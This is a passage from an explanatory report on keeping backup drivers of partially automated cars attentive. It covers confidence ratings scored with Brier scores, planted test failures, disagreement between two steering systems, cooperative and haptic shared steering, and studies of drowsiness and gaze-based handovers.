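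One response is to make the software more cautious. Kuribayashi and colleagues have the car treat every doubtful case as a danger, so that the driver only has to dismiss false alarms. They don't ask the driver to look for missed hazards, because people are bad at watching continuously and at noticing what a system has left out. This makes sense if the car can be relied on to catch its own misses, but in a Level 2 car or a test vehicle the driver still has to catch them.

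The car could also ask routine questions about things it has already classified with confidence. These would keep the driver in practice, and wrong answers might reveal someone who had stopped looking. They would seldom expose a silent error, though, because a car that asked about a random 1% of objects would ask about only around 1% of its silent errors. Routine questions are a kind of driving-related prompt, so the conflicting results on those prompts apply here too. None of these experiments compared routine questions with questions the car needed answered.

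The most direct approach is to let the driver warn the car without being asked. Wang, Weisswange and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level*, built a simulator prototype for motorway driving. If the driver expects another vehicle to cut in, the driver looks at it and presses a button. The software then treats the cut-in as certain and decides whether to slow down or change lanes. In one test drive, the software had not predicted that a van would join from a slip road. The car slowed smoothly with the driver's warning but braked hard without it.

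These were demonstrations by the developers, who had not yet run a user study of the prototype. A screen showed which vehicles the software already expected to change lanes, so the driver could see what it had missed. Even so, the driver sometimes reported a cut-in that the software had just predicted, because both had only a few seconds to notice it. Unlike an answer to a request, this kind of correction can deal with silent errors, but it works only if the driver is already watching the road.

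## Rating confidence and comparing the driver's judgement with the system's

Drivers can warn a car about a silent error only if they notice it and decide to report it. Confidence ratings would make reporting routine. About every 30 seconds, the driver would rate how likely the system is to cope with the road ahead, and a computer would compare the rating with the system's own confidence or planned action. Because the driver doesn't wait for a request from the car, the ratings could reveal problems that the software hasn't detected.

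No published experiment appears to have tested whether giving such ratings keeps a supervising driver attentive. The closest evidence comes from studies that used ratings to measure trust, and from systems that check for errors by comparing two sets of decisions. Failures are so rare that the usual way of scoring probability ratings can favour a driver who never looks at the road.

### How the scheme would work

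In a test vehicle, the scheme could run like this:

1. A tone sounds every 30 seconds. The driver says the percentage chance that the system will handle the next 30 seconds without help, and can give a new rating at any other time.
2. The car's computer stores the rating with the time, the video, the system's own confidence and the path it plans to follow.
3. Software compares the rating with the system's confidence and responds to any large difference.
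4. After the drive, engineers check what happened and review the moments of disagreement.

A scale from 1 to 5 might be quicker, but engineers can check a percentage against what happened. Either way, a driver who sees immediate danger should brake before giving a rating.

The response in step 3 would depend on who is doubtful:

| | System confident | System doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver confident** | Carry on | Tell the driver what the system is unsure about |
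| **Driver doubtful** | Slow down or leave more room, and save the video for review | Slow down and have the driver take over |

Ratings add most when the driver is doubtful and the system is confident, which is where silent errors occur.

The designer must also decide whether to show the driver the system's confidence. Fridman (2019), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describes a prototype that always displays the system's confidence and its estimate of the scene's risk. This may help the driver understand the car's limits, but a driver who has just read "95%" is likely to give a rating close to that, so comparing the two ratings reveals very little.

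*Towards trustworthy automation* (Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2016) reports a small experiment that gives another reason for caution about showing drivers the system's confidence. Ten people watched videos in a simulator while the car drove itself for three to five minutes at a time, then had five seconds' notice to take over. One display used a smiling, neutral or frowning face to show the car's confidence, and others showed where a hazard was or what kind it was. The paper concludes that showing the car's uncertainty made drivers' experience and performance worse, whereas pointing out the hazard improved their awareness and their driving after the takeover. However, its overall ranking of the displays places the face above a plain display with neither feature, so the harm can't have been very consistent. It is probably safest to hide the system's confidence until the driver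 has answered, and then to name the hazard instead of displaying a number.

### Who has proposed it

The 2018 Tempe crash prompted many suggestions for improving the work of backup drivers, but no published proposal appears to combine regular ratings, a log of the system's confidence and a response to disagreement. Several people proposed parts of this combination.

Two months after the crash, Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars who had advised Uber's self-driving unit, argued in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) that companies should try to improve their drivers' diligence and also measure it, by estimating "the odds that a safety driver will miss a safety incident". He reasoned that the car and the driver tend to fail at different times, so a company that knows both failure rates can estimate how safe they are together. He also suggested that the car make a sound whenever it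 ignores a detected object as a sensor error. This would alert the driver to a doubtful judgement as the car made it, but the driver would not be asked for an opinion.

A reader of Templeton's article came closer to an active task by asking whether backup drivers could borrow "pointing and calling" from Japanese railways, where staff point at a signal and say its status aloud. A backup driver might call "traffic light green" or "crosswalk clear". Templeton replied that backup drivers generally anticipate problems, check whether the car seems to be handling them, and step in if it does not. To give a confidence rating, drivers would have to put the result of that silent check into words.

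*Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* does not list ratings among the changes in Uber's plan for returning to the road.

Google already had a simple version of this comparison. According to *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?*, the company told its safety drivers to take control at any sign of doubt. Engineers could later replay the situation in a simulator to see what the car would have done, and they treated any mistake it would have made as an urgent bug. In effect, the drivers gave a confidence rating with two values, and taking over meant "doubtful".

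Google's rule is safe, but frequent takeovers make a test less informative. Futurism's *What's More Dangerous Than a Human Driving a Car?* notes that stepping in too early leaves the system's abilities untested and annoys the engineers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Stanford CIS, thought one week of Uber's figures suggested that drivers regularly intervened out of caution, even when no crash was imminent. Ratings would let a driver record a mild doubt without taking over, but the driver might then record a doubt when they should brake.

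### What studies of repeated ratings have found

Robotics researchers have asked people for repeated ratings for years, mainly to track trust. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Understanding and Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, one long collaboration aimed to estimate a user's trust in real time so that the robot could adjust its behaviour. In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) describe the ideal as trust that rises when the robot performs well and falls when it performs badly.

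People's trust does not closely follow performance. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) varied a robot's reliability while people worked with it. Ratings collected during the run showed a loss of trust after early failures that a questionnaire at the end would have missed, which is a good reason to ask repeatedly. But trust was also slow to change, so a driver's rating may still reflect how the car behaved several minutes ago. Telling people how confident the robot was also changed how they divided control with it, independently of their trust, so stated trust doesn't fully predict what people will do.

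In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. If that holds in cars, a driver whose morning has gone smoothly may give high ratings however well or badly the software performs.

The most worrying result for this scheme is in the project's report on the grants database Grantome, where the researchers found that reducing an operator's awareness of the situation increased the operator's trust in the robot. A driver who stops watching the road might therefore give higher ratings because they don't notice any problems.

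Trust may in turn reduce watching. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that drivers who trust automation more tend to look at the road less. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka, 2019) reports a simulator study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Drivers in the study who trusted the system completely tended to move their feet far from the pedals and intervened later in dangerous situations. A long run of "100" ratings could therefore mean that the road is clear or that the driver has become complacent. The rating alone can't distinguish these, but a camera pointed at the driver's eyes or feet might help to do so.

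Experimenters have also had trouble deciding when to ask for ratings. They usually either require one at regular intervals or let people give one whenever they like.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), people supervised a simulated autonomous system and reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each reported change moved their recorded trust by five percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused. This ensured regular ratings, but traffic on a public road can't be paused until a driver answers. The experimenters also gave points for correct answers to keep people engaged in quiet periods, so they did not rely on the ratings to hold attention.

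In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), 65 people commanded a robot arm in a simulated space station and could move a trust slider whenever they chose. They said afterwards that they had timed their ratings mainly by the robot's progress, but in the data, trust and the robot's performance explained little of when they moved the slider. If drivers behave the same way, a voluntary rating system could not treat a lack of new ratings as a sign that all is well.

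The paper recommends that trust ratings take as little attention away from the task as possible. That makes sense for measuring trust, but a task meant to sustain attention has to demand some. A slider that people can move without thinking probably does little to keep them alert.

The closest on-road example of continuous reporting is a recent Dutch study by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a Renault, at a dummy steering wheel with a live view of the road, while a hidden human drove. The setup imitated a Level 3 system for traffic jams, so the assessors were free to look away. They had to say aloud what they saw and thought, with reminders from the experimenter as needed. They generally stayed attentive and ready to act.

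Talking may have helped the participants, but their profession, the novelty of the car or having an experimenter in the next seat may also have helped. Everyone talked, so the study has no silent group for comparison. The authors limit their conclusion to short periods of use.

For now, the best guide to whether ratings sustain attention is the research on driving-related prompts, since a request for a rating is a question about the road and traffic. The results of that research are mixed. Ratings also have an extra weakness, because a driver who says "99" every 30 seconds without watching the road will still be right nearly every time.

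### Calibration and the Brier score

A driver's ratings are well calibrated if they match how often the car copes. If the driver says 90% on a hundred occasions, the car should cope on about 90 of them.

The standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. For each rating, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability that the car will cope, and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A driver who says 0.9 scores 0.01 when the car copes and 0.81 when it fails. The scores are then averaged over all the ratings, and a lower average is better. Someone who always says 0.5 averages 0.25.

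The score works well for events that happen fairly often, such as rain, but less well for rare failures. Suppose the car fails in one interval out of 1,000. A driver who always gives a confidence of 0.999 without looking scores 0.000001 in each of the 999 good intervals and about 0.998 in the bad one. The average is about 0.001, which is nearly perfect. The driver is also perfectly calibrated, even though the ratings don't show which interval was dangerous.

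A driver who pays attention can easily score worse. For example, a driver might say 0.5 when worried and 0.999 otherwise, and might worry in 80% of the intervals in which the car fails and 2% of those in which it copes. The 20 or so needless worries in 1,000 intervals each add 0.25 to the total, and the average score is 0.0054, more than five times as bad as that of the driver who never looks.

The attentive driver says 0.5 when worried, which is too low. With these error rates, the car would still cope about 96% of those times, so a calibrated driver would say 0.96. But that would improve the average score only to 0.00097, about 3% better than the score of a driver who doesn't look. No company could detect so small a difference from a few weeks of driving.

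More data helps only slowly. If the car really handles 99.9% of intervals without failing, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 intervals will contain no failure. If it fails twice as often, the chance is still 14%. A driver could therefore rate half-minute intervals for more than eight hours and produce little evidence about whether 0.999 was the right answer.

Takeovers cause another problem, because once the driver has braked, nobody knows whether the car would have handled the situation. Engineers can replay the moment in a simulator, as Google's engineers did, but they have to guess how other road users would have reacted. If they leave takeovers out of the score, they discard the cases in which the driver's judgement mattered most, but if they count every takeover as a failure, a nervous driver who gave a low rating can confirm it simply by taking over.

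### Planting test events

One way to deal with a shortage of failures is to create artificial ones. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the machine records a hit and shows that it was a test. If the screener clears the bag, the machine records a miss and shows the mistake. The screeners' supervisors therefore know how many of these threats each screener had a chance to find, which they could not know for real bombs.

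Planted events would fix the scoring problem as well. Suppose a company adds 20 test failures to every 1,000 ordinary half-minute intervals, or one about every 25 minutes, and the driver can't tell them from real ones:

| Driver | Average Brier score, ordinary driving | Average Brier score with planted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.999 without looking | 0.0010 | 0.0205 |
| Watches, and says 0.5 when worried | 0.0054 | 0.0131 |

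The driver who watches now has the better score. A company could also ignore the Brier score and count how many planted failures each driver reported, but it would need quite a few planted failures to get a precise figure. If a driver catches 80% of failures on average, a test with 25 events will typically give a figure between 64% and 96%, and a test with 100 events will give one between 72% and 88%.

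Planting a failure on a road is much harder than planting a picture in a suitcase. An X-ray screener works from an image, which software can alter, and a false alarm costs a minute's search. A driver looks through a windscreen and may respond by braking hard in front of a lorry. There are at least three ways round this, all with drawbacks:

- **Staged hazards on a closed track.** A dummy pedestrian can step out safely, but drivers know that they are on a track and expect something to happen.
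- **Simulator sessions.** Templeton suggests testing drivers in simulators as well as on the road. A company can make the car fail as often as it likes, but it learns how well the driver watches in a simulator, not on the third hour of a real shift.
- **False plans on a display.** If the car shows its intended path, it could show a wrong one, such as driving through a red light, while following the correct one. This could run on public roads, but the driver would have to watch a screen and might still brake suddenly. Worse, drivers could learn to assume that an alarming plan is only a test.

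I would start with simulator sessions, then check the results on the track. A fake plan on a public road seems too likely to cause an accident.

Frequent test events might also keep drivers more alert by giving them something to find. They wouldn't entirely prevent attention from declining, since people in Mishler and Chen's experiment had frequent hazards to report and still missed more of them as the drive went on.

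### Two machines that disagree

Companies can also look for errors by comparing two automated systems, which aren't subject to boredom. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) propose running a second system alongside the one in control and asking a person to decide when the two disagree. They argue that "disagreement may contain as much if not more critical information than agreement", especially when both systems are good at the task.

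They first tried the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two image-recognition networks gave different answers for 11,645 photographs, or 23.3% of the test set. If a person labelled all of those correctly, as the researchers assumed, the main network's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Sending the person the same number of randomly chosen photographs would reduce it only to 19.3%, because the main network made more of its errors on photographs where the two networks disagreed.

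The second network gave the same wrong answer on about 42% of the photographs that the main network got wrong, so no person would have seen those photographs. A second machine reduces silent errors but does not remove them.

The driving version compared the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot with a neural network that chose a steering angle from video of the road. The comparison worked as follows:

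1. Limit both steering angles to the range from −10 to 10 degrees, and rescale them to run from −1 to 1.
2. Find the difference between them in each video frame, and add up the differences over one second, or 30 frames.
3. Report a disagreement if the total exceeds a threshold.

The best threshold was 10. That corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees, sustained for a full second.

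Fridman and his co-authors tested this on 6,500 disengagements, the moments when Autopilot gave up control or the driver took it. The system distinguished the seconds around a disengagement from ordinary driving with 90.4% accuracy. However, half the test samples came from around disengagements, which are much less common on the road. In the 420 hours of data, a disengagement occurred about every four minutes, and the six-second periods around them made up only 2.6% of the total. If the system wrongly flagged 9.6% of ordinary driving, about four in five of the seconds it flagged would be false alarms.

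A disengagement isn't necessarily an error either, since a driver may take over just to leave the motorway. The second network was also not fully independent of Autopilot, because it had been trained to steer on recordings of Autopilot keeping its lane. It may have been better at detecting unusual behaviour by Autopilot than at detecting Autopilot's usual errors.

The team also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it compared the two steering commands in real time and displayed a warning in red text on a large central screen. In a demonstration during the evening rush hour, it appeared to warn the driver of several difficult situations in advance. Nobody has shown that such warnings make drivers supervise better. Templeton points out that with any add-on alarm, drivers may look away because they expect it to beep.

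### Comparing the driver's steering or gaze with the system's plan

A confidence-rating scheme compares the driver's judgement with the system's, whereas in *Arguing Machines* the person settles disagreements between two systems. Comparing the driver with the system is attractive because people and software probably make different mistakes. Templeton suggests that their errors are roughly independent, and that drivers may be more careful in the complicated situations where software struggles. But he adds that drivers become complacent as the car improves, which would make their judgement least reliable in the best cars.

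Drivers can show their judgement through their driving instead of speaking. In what Templeton calls shadow driving, a person drives a car fitted with the full set of sensors, and engineers later run the self-driving software on the recordings and look for decisions that differ greatly from the person's. Driving keeps the person fully occupied. The method can compare only one decision at a time, because if the software would have braked earlier, everything after that point would have happened differently, and the recording can't show how.

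The driver's gaze is another possible source of information, and it is available while the car drives itself. In *Human-Vehicle Cooperative Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving Under Complex Traffic Environments*, Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2022) combined drivers' gaze points with the car's camera images, which helped the software detect objects that might pose a risk and predict where they would move. The researchers did not use gaze to raise an alarm when the driver's judgement differed from the system's.

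An alarm could use the same data. If the driver keeps looking at something at the roadside that the software has not registered, the car could slow down slightly. This would take no effort from the driver, so it isn't an active task and gives the driver no extra reason to watch. People in automated cars also look at many things that don't matter, including billboards.

### Forty real errors and two thousand false objections

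Somebody has to decide what to do when the driver's judgement differs from the system's, whether that judgement comes from a rating, a steering angle or a glance. This is hard because most disagreements will be false alarms, even with a good driver.

Suppose a driver judges 100,000 of the system's decisions, 50 of which are wrong. The driver objects to 80% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the correct ones, which makes 40 correct objections and 1,999 mistaken ones. When this driver objects, the system is wrong only about 2% of the time.

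At one judgement every 30 seconds, 100,000 judgements take 833 hours, or about 208 four-hour shifts. The driver would raise nearly ten false objections in each shift and one true objection roughly every five shifts. If the car slowed sharply after every objection, it would do so needlessly about every 25 minutes, and the driver would soon learn not to object.

The company can ask for stronger doubts before it acts, for example by responding to ratings below 50% but not to those below 90%. The formulas from signal detection theory show what this gains and loses. The driver in the example has a d′ of about 2.9. If that stays the same and only the threshold moves, the results are:

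| False objection rate | Errors caught, out of 50 | False objections | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 | 9,995 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 40 | 1,999 | 2% |
| 0.2% | 25 | 200 | 11% |
| 0.02% | 13 | 20 | 39% |

Moving from 2% to 0.2% removes nine out of ten false objections but leaves 15 more errors unreported. Even the strictest threshold in the table produces more false objections than true ones, and three-quarters of the errors still go unreported.

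The right threshold depends on what an objection triggers. If it triggers a review after the drive, the threshold can be lenient. At a 2% false objection rate, engineers would have about 17 hours of video to watch instead of 833, and those 17 hours would contain 40 of the 50 errors. If it makes the car leave a slightly larger gap to the car in front, a moderate threshold would do, because a mistaken objection does little harm. Sudden braking in traffic needs much stronger evidence because it is dangerous in itself.

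A second machine could help filter the objections. Suppose the car acts only if the driver and an automated checker both object, and the checker catches 90.4% of errors and wrongly flags 9.6% of correct decisions. If the two make mistakes independently, 36 true objections and 192 false ones remain. That is better than the driver's strict threshold, which catches only 25 errors with about the same number of false objections. The calculation is optimistic because I took the checker's figures from a test on disengagements instead of errors, and because a dirty or confusing road sign may well fool both the driver and the checker.

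These examples also assume that the driver is equally good throughout, which the vigilance decrement makes unlikely.

### What a delay costs

People in the *CooperationCaptcha* experiment took 5.4 seconds on average to name an object aloud. A car at 45 miles per hour travels 66 feet per second, so it would cover more than 350 feet in that time. A numerical confidence rating may be quicker to say than the name of a road sign, but the driver still has to look, judge and speak.

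Scheduled ratings add a longer delay. If drivers give one every 30 seconds, the next rating will come an average of 15 seconds after a problem begins at a random moment. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had at most four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. There would have been about a 13% chance of a scheduled rating falling within those four seconds, and even then the operator would have needed the time to brake.

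An automated comparison is much faster. Fridman's system took less than 200 milliseconds from camera to screen. However, it also added up the disagreement over a full second, and the driver then had to read the warning and react.

Ratings are better suited to problems that develop slowly. A driver may notice that heavy rain is starting, that the lane markings are getting fainter, or that the car has passed the last three cyclists too closely, and say "70" well before anything goes wrong. For these problems, drivers' slowness to lose trust matters more than the seconds they spend speaking, because they may keep saying "99" through the first of those close passes.

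## Steering along with the system or taking turns with it

A driver who thinks the car is passing a cyclist too closely can say "70", or can steer a little further out. Steering is quicker, and it deals with the problem as well as reporting it. It also leaves the driver doing part of the real job, which may hold attention better than a question or a rating. There are four main ways to involve the driver's hands:

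| Arrangement | Who steers | Effect of a slight turn of the wheel by the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the wheel for a sensor | The system | The sensor registers that a hand is there |
| Cooperative steering | The system, with the driver free to join in | The car moves over within its lane, and lane centring stays on |
| Haptic shared control | Both, all the time | The wheel settles between the driver's angle and the system's |
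| Scheduled manual driving | One at a time | The car responds as usual during the driver's turn |

A car can combine these. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, for example, requires a hand on the wheel and also allows cooperative steering.

### A hand on the wheel

Holding the wheel is barely a task, since the driver can satisfy the sensor without steering the car, but it may still help in an emergency. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (2020), Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues had 26 students supervise a partially automated car in a desktop simulator, half with a hand on the wheel and half with their hands off. The students also did a memory task on a laptop beside the screen. The experimenters had programmed the car to drive into two obstacles blocking the road, a fallen tree after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two.

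Ten of the 13 students with their hands off did nothing about the tree, compared with two of the 13 with a hand on the wheel. By the time they reached the motorcycle, they had all just seen the car fail, and only two in each group did nothing.

The students with a hand on the wheel were no more attentive. An eye-tracking system classed them as distracted 74% of the time, compared with 76% for the hands-off group and 53% for people who drove the car themselves. The paper suggests that touching the wheel reminds people that they are responsible for steering, but it also says that some of the hands-off students may not have been sure they were allowed to intervene. The drives lasted less than three minutes, which is too short to study the vigilance decrement. In a test-track experiment, some drivers crashed even with their hands on the wheel.

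### Cars that stay on and cars that switch off

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has a simple test for cooperative steering. A driver gently steers from one side of the lane to the other with the system on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how four systems responded:

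| System | Hands | Response when the driver steers within the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Can be off on some roads | Lane centring stays on |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Must be on | Lane centring stays on |
| GM Super Cruise | Can be off on some roads | Lane centring stops, and can resume once the driver re-centres the car and stops steering |
| Tesla Autopilot | Must be on | Lane centring stops until the driver reactivates it |

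These results are from 2024, and carmakers can change how a system behaves with a software update. The results don't cover Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 or Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

One argument for switching lane centring off when the driver steers is that, if it stays on, a driver who believes it is off may be surprised when it starts to steer. But the opposite mistake looks at least as dangerous, because a driver who moves over to avoid a lorry and believes that lane centring is still on may relax when nothing is steering the car.

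A system that stays on while the driver steers doesn't necessarily cooperate. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues note in *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024) that some systems resist so strongly that drivers complain of "fighting" them. Some carmakers make the system resist firmly at first, then quickly give way as the driver keeps turning.

### What 1,260 owners said they would do

Mueller and her co-authors surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these four systems, about 315 for each make. They watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint in a car of their own make with the system on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line between them. In the third, the pickup and trailer first swerved in and out of their lane. After each video, owners said whether they would steer to one side of the lane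 and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Would steer to one side** | | | | |
| Clear road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Steady trailer | 27% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
| Swerving trailer | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| **Would have no hands on the wheel** | | | | |
| Clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Steady trailer | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Swerving trailer | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

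On the clear road, owners of the cooperative systems (Ford and Nissan) were 36% more likely than Tesla and GM owners to choose steering to one side. They were 26% more likely to do so with the steady trailer and 29% more likely with the swerving one. These figures are adjusted for what the owners said they would do in the same situation without the system.

Owners of cooperative systems were also 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, and 48% less likely beside the swerving one. There was no reliable difference on the clear road. These figures are adjusted for how often owners usually drove hands-free.

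The 40% and 48% represent small absolute differences because few owners of any make chose "no hands". The gap is roughly between one owner in 20 and one in 10. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 9% to 61% for the steady trailer and 22% to 67% for the swerving one.

Differences between makes are a more serious problem. Nissan owners were the least likely to choose "no hands", but Nissan also requires hands on the wheel. The survey allows a partial check, because Ford's cooperative system and GM's noncooperative one both permit hands-free driving, while Nissan's cooperative system and Tesla's noncooperative one both forbid it. Beside the swerving trailer, 7% of Ford owners chose "no hands" compared with 11% of GM owners, and 3% of Nissan owners compared with 9% of Tesla owners. The share was lower for the cooperative system in both pairs, so the rule about hands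 can't be the whole explanation.

The buyers may differ too. 27% of Ford owners and 29% of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side on the clear road with the system off, compared with 16% of Tesla owners and 19% of GM owners. The analysis adjusted for that answer, but Tesla and Nissan buyers may also differ in ways the survey did not measure.

It is also unclear how the design could have influenced the owners, because most of them misunderstood it. In all four groups, most owners thought that their system stayed on when they steered within the lane, and only a small minority thought that it switched off completely. Mueller suggests that drivers of noncooperative cars become less willing to steer because having to keep reactivating the system is a nuisance. Drivers could form this habit without being able to describe what the car does, but it would be odd if the nuisance put them off,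 since most of them don't seem to have noticed it.

Finally, the results come from an online survey. Saying that you would grip the wheel beside a swerving trailer takes no effort, and the videos directed everyone's attention to the trailer, which a supervising driver would have to notice without help. The survey is decent evidence that cooperative steering makes people more willing to act, but it didn't test whether they watch the road better.

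### Ratings and rules

IIHS uses the same steering test in its ratings of partial automation safeguards, which gives carmakers a reason to keep lane centring on while the driver steers. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, also grades assisted driving systems. These ratings inform buyers, but carmakers don't have to follow them. Neither IIHS nor Mueller and colleagues mention a law that requires cooperative steering, and the survey paper describes partial automation as "unregulated technology".

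A car that allows cooperative steering still lets drivers choose whether to steer. Between 66% and 76% of owners of each make preferred to let the system steer on its own, and some were unwilling to steer or hold the wheel in any of the three videos. Such drivers may need a design that requires them to take part continuously.

### Two torques on one wheel

Haptic shared control does this by having a motor and the driver turn the same steering wheel at once. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* identifies three torques, or twisting forces, on the wheel. One comes from the driver, one from the system's motor, and one from the road wheels, which tend to straighten themselves. The steering wheel holds still when the three balance:

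driver torque + system torque + restoring torque = 0

In a common design, which Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe, the motor imitates a spring. The spring pulls the wheel towards the angle that the system has calculated as best:

system torque = K(θs − θ)

Here θ is the wheel's actual angle, θs is the system's angle, and K is the stiffness of the spring. The further the driver turns the wheel from θs, the harder the motor pulls it back. The driver's arms act roughly like a second spring, with stiffness H, pulling towards the driver's chosen angle θd. Leaving out the restoring torque, the wheel settles at a weighted average of the two angles:

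θ = (Hθd + Kθs) / (H + K)

Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees to avoid a pothole, but the system hasn't detected the pothole and is steering straight ahead. If H is 0.3 newton metres per degree and K is 0.2, the wheel settles at 6 degrees. If K is 0.6, it settles at 3.3 degrees. The driver can still reach 10 degrees by pushing harder, which takes 2 newton metres against the softer spring and 6 against the stiffer one. On an ordinary steering wheel, those torques are like hanging about one kilogram and three kilograms from the rim, respectively.

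The stiffness K therefore sets the system's authority. When K is zero, the driver steers alone, and when K is too large for the driver to overpower, the system steers alone. Between these extremes, designers can cap the motor's force below what a person can produce, so that the driver can always override the system. Most of the designers whose work Abbink and his co-authors reviewed seem to have set K by trial and error.

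Some designs change K during the drive. One raises it as the car nears the edge of the lane, which helps a driver who is drifting but hinders one who is leaving the lane on purpose. *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* describes a system that instead measures the driver's muscle activity with sensors and gives up authority when the driver grips harder.

Shared control could also make handovers smoother. In a curve, the steering motor's torque balances the restoring torque, so the steering becomes unstable if the system suddenly switches off. *Transferring From Automated to Manual Driving When Traversing a Curve* proposes shared control to avoid this instability when the driver takes over.

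### Better steering, but no test of watching

Shared control is attractive for a supervising driver because the driver can feel errors that the system gives no warning of. If the system starts to follow the wrong lane marking, the driver feels the wheel pull the wrong way. Abbink and his co-authors expect this to make errors easier to catch than beeps do, but they say that nobody had proved it by 2011.

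The experiments had shown that shared control improved steering. In *Sharing control with haptics* (Mulder, Abbink and Boer, 2012), 42 people drove round curves in a simulator. With shared control, their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller than in manual driving, and they reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often. With the automatic controller alone, the deviation was 35% smaller than in manual driving. The case for keeping the driver's hands involved therefore depends on what happens when the controller is wrong, which this comparison did not test.

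In an earlier experiment, *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie found that shared control improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the driver's need to look at the road by about 29%. But when they put obstacles in the system's path, creating a conflict between driver and system, drivers worked harder and hit more obstacles than when steering alone, according to Abbink and colleagues. This happened although the designers had kept the motor's force low to allow lane changes.

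Later designs reduced the conflict. In one, the system switches to a new path when the driver pushes firmly towards the next lane, which feels like pushing the car over a small hill. Using the turn signal reduces the force needed. In another, the motor stops holding the wheel straight when something blocks the road, so the driver can easily turn either way, and then helps to complete the turn. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often with this second design than when steering manually, and reacted at least 100 milliseconds sooner. But it works only if the system has detected the obstacle.

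The reduced need to look at the road could help or harm supervision. Drivers might use the spare attention to check their mirrors, or they might read billboards, as drivers did in the simulator experiment by Eddine and her co-authors. Most studies of shared control compared it with manual driving over short periods, so they can't show whether, after an hour, people supervise better with shared control than with ordinary partial automation.

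### Harder steering as a cure for drowsiness

Rayes, Short and colleagues (2019) studied longer drives in *Effectiveness of Workload-Based Drowsy Driving Countermeasures*. Thirty drivers aged 21 to 70 made a three-hour trip in a simulator. They were normally rested, so any drowsiness came from the dull drive. An experimenter watched for drowsiness using a measure of eyelid closure. When a driver became drowsy, the experimenter made the steering more demanding, started a trivia game or played music.

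*Strategies for Combating Drowsy Driving Using Adaptive Workload and Secondary Task Countermeasures*, another report of the study, adds that each treatment lasted five minutes and that drivers had an average of 8.8 drowsy episodes. The treatments restored alertness in these shares of cases:

| Treatment | Drivers restored to alertness |
|---|---|
| Harder steering | 98% |
| Trivia | 87% |
| Music | 68% |

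The researchers describe steering and trivia as equally effective, so the 11-point gap is not a good reason to prefer steering. Music was the benchmark, and some drivers might have become more alert without any treatment. The drivers became drowsy repeatedly over three hours, which suggests that five minutes of either task relieves drowsiness only temporarily.

The reports don't mention automation, and harder steering is difficult to provide in a car that steers itself. Mueller and colleagues point out that most systems are meant for straight roads, where steering takes little more than small adjustments. A carmaker could weaken the lane centring so that the driver had to correct it more often, but unlike trivia, this would make the car depend more on a driver who had just shown signs of falling asleep.

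### Backup steering and forced handovers

Another approach is to decide who steers by where the driver is looking. *Adaptive automation* compared two opposite ways of doing this with 31 people in a desktop simulator. They drove along an empty road at 70 km/h, and a beep told them six times per drive to change a CD beside the steering wheel. Each person made three drives of just under six minutes:

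- In the manual drive, the person did all the steering.
- In the backup drive, the person steered, but the car took over after the person had looked away for 1.5 seconds. It returned control after the person had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds.
- In the forced drive, the car steered, but it handed control to the person after 1.5 seconds of looking away. It took over again once the person had been looking at the road for 4.5 seconds.

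The typical (median) results were:

| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance while the person was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

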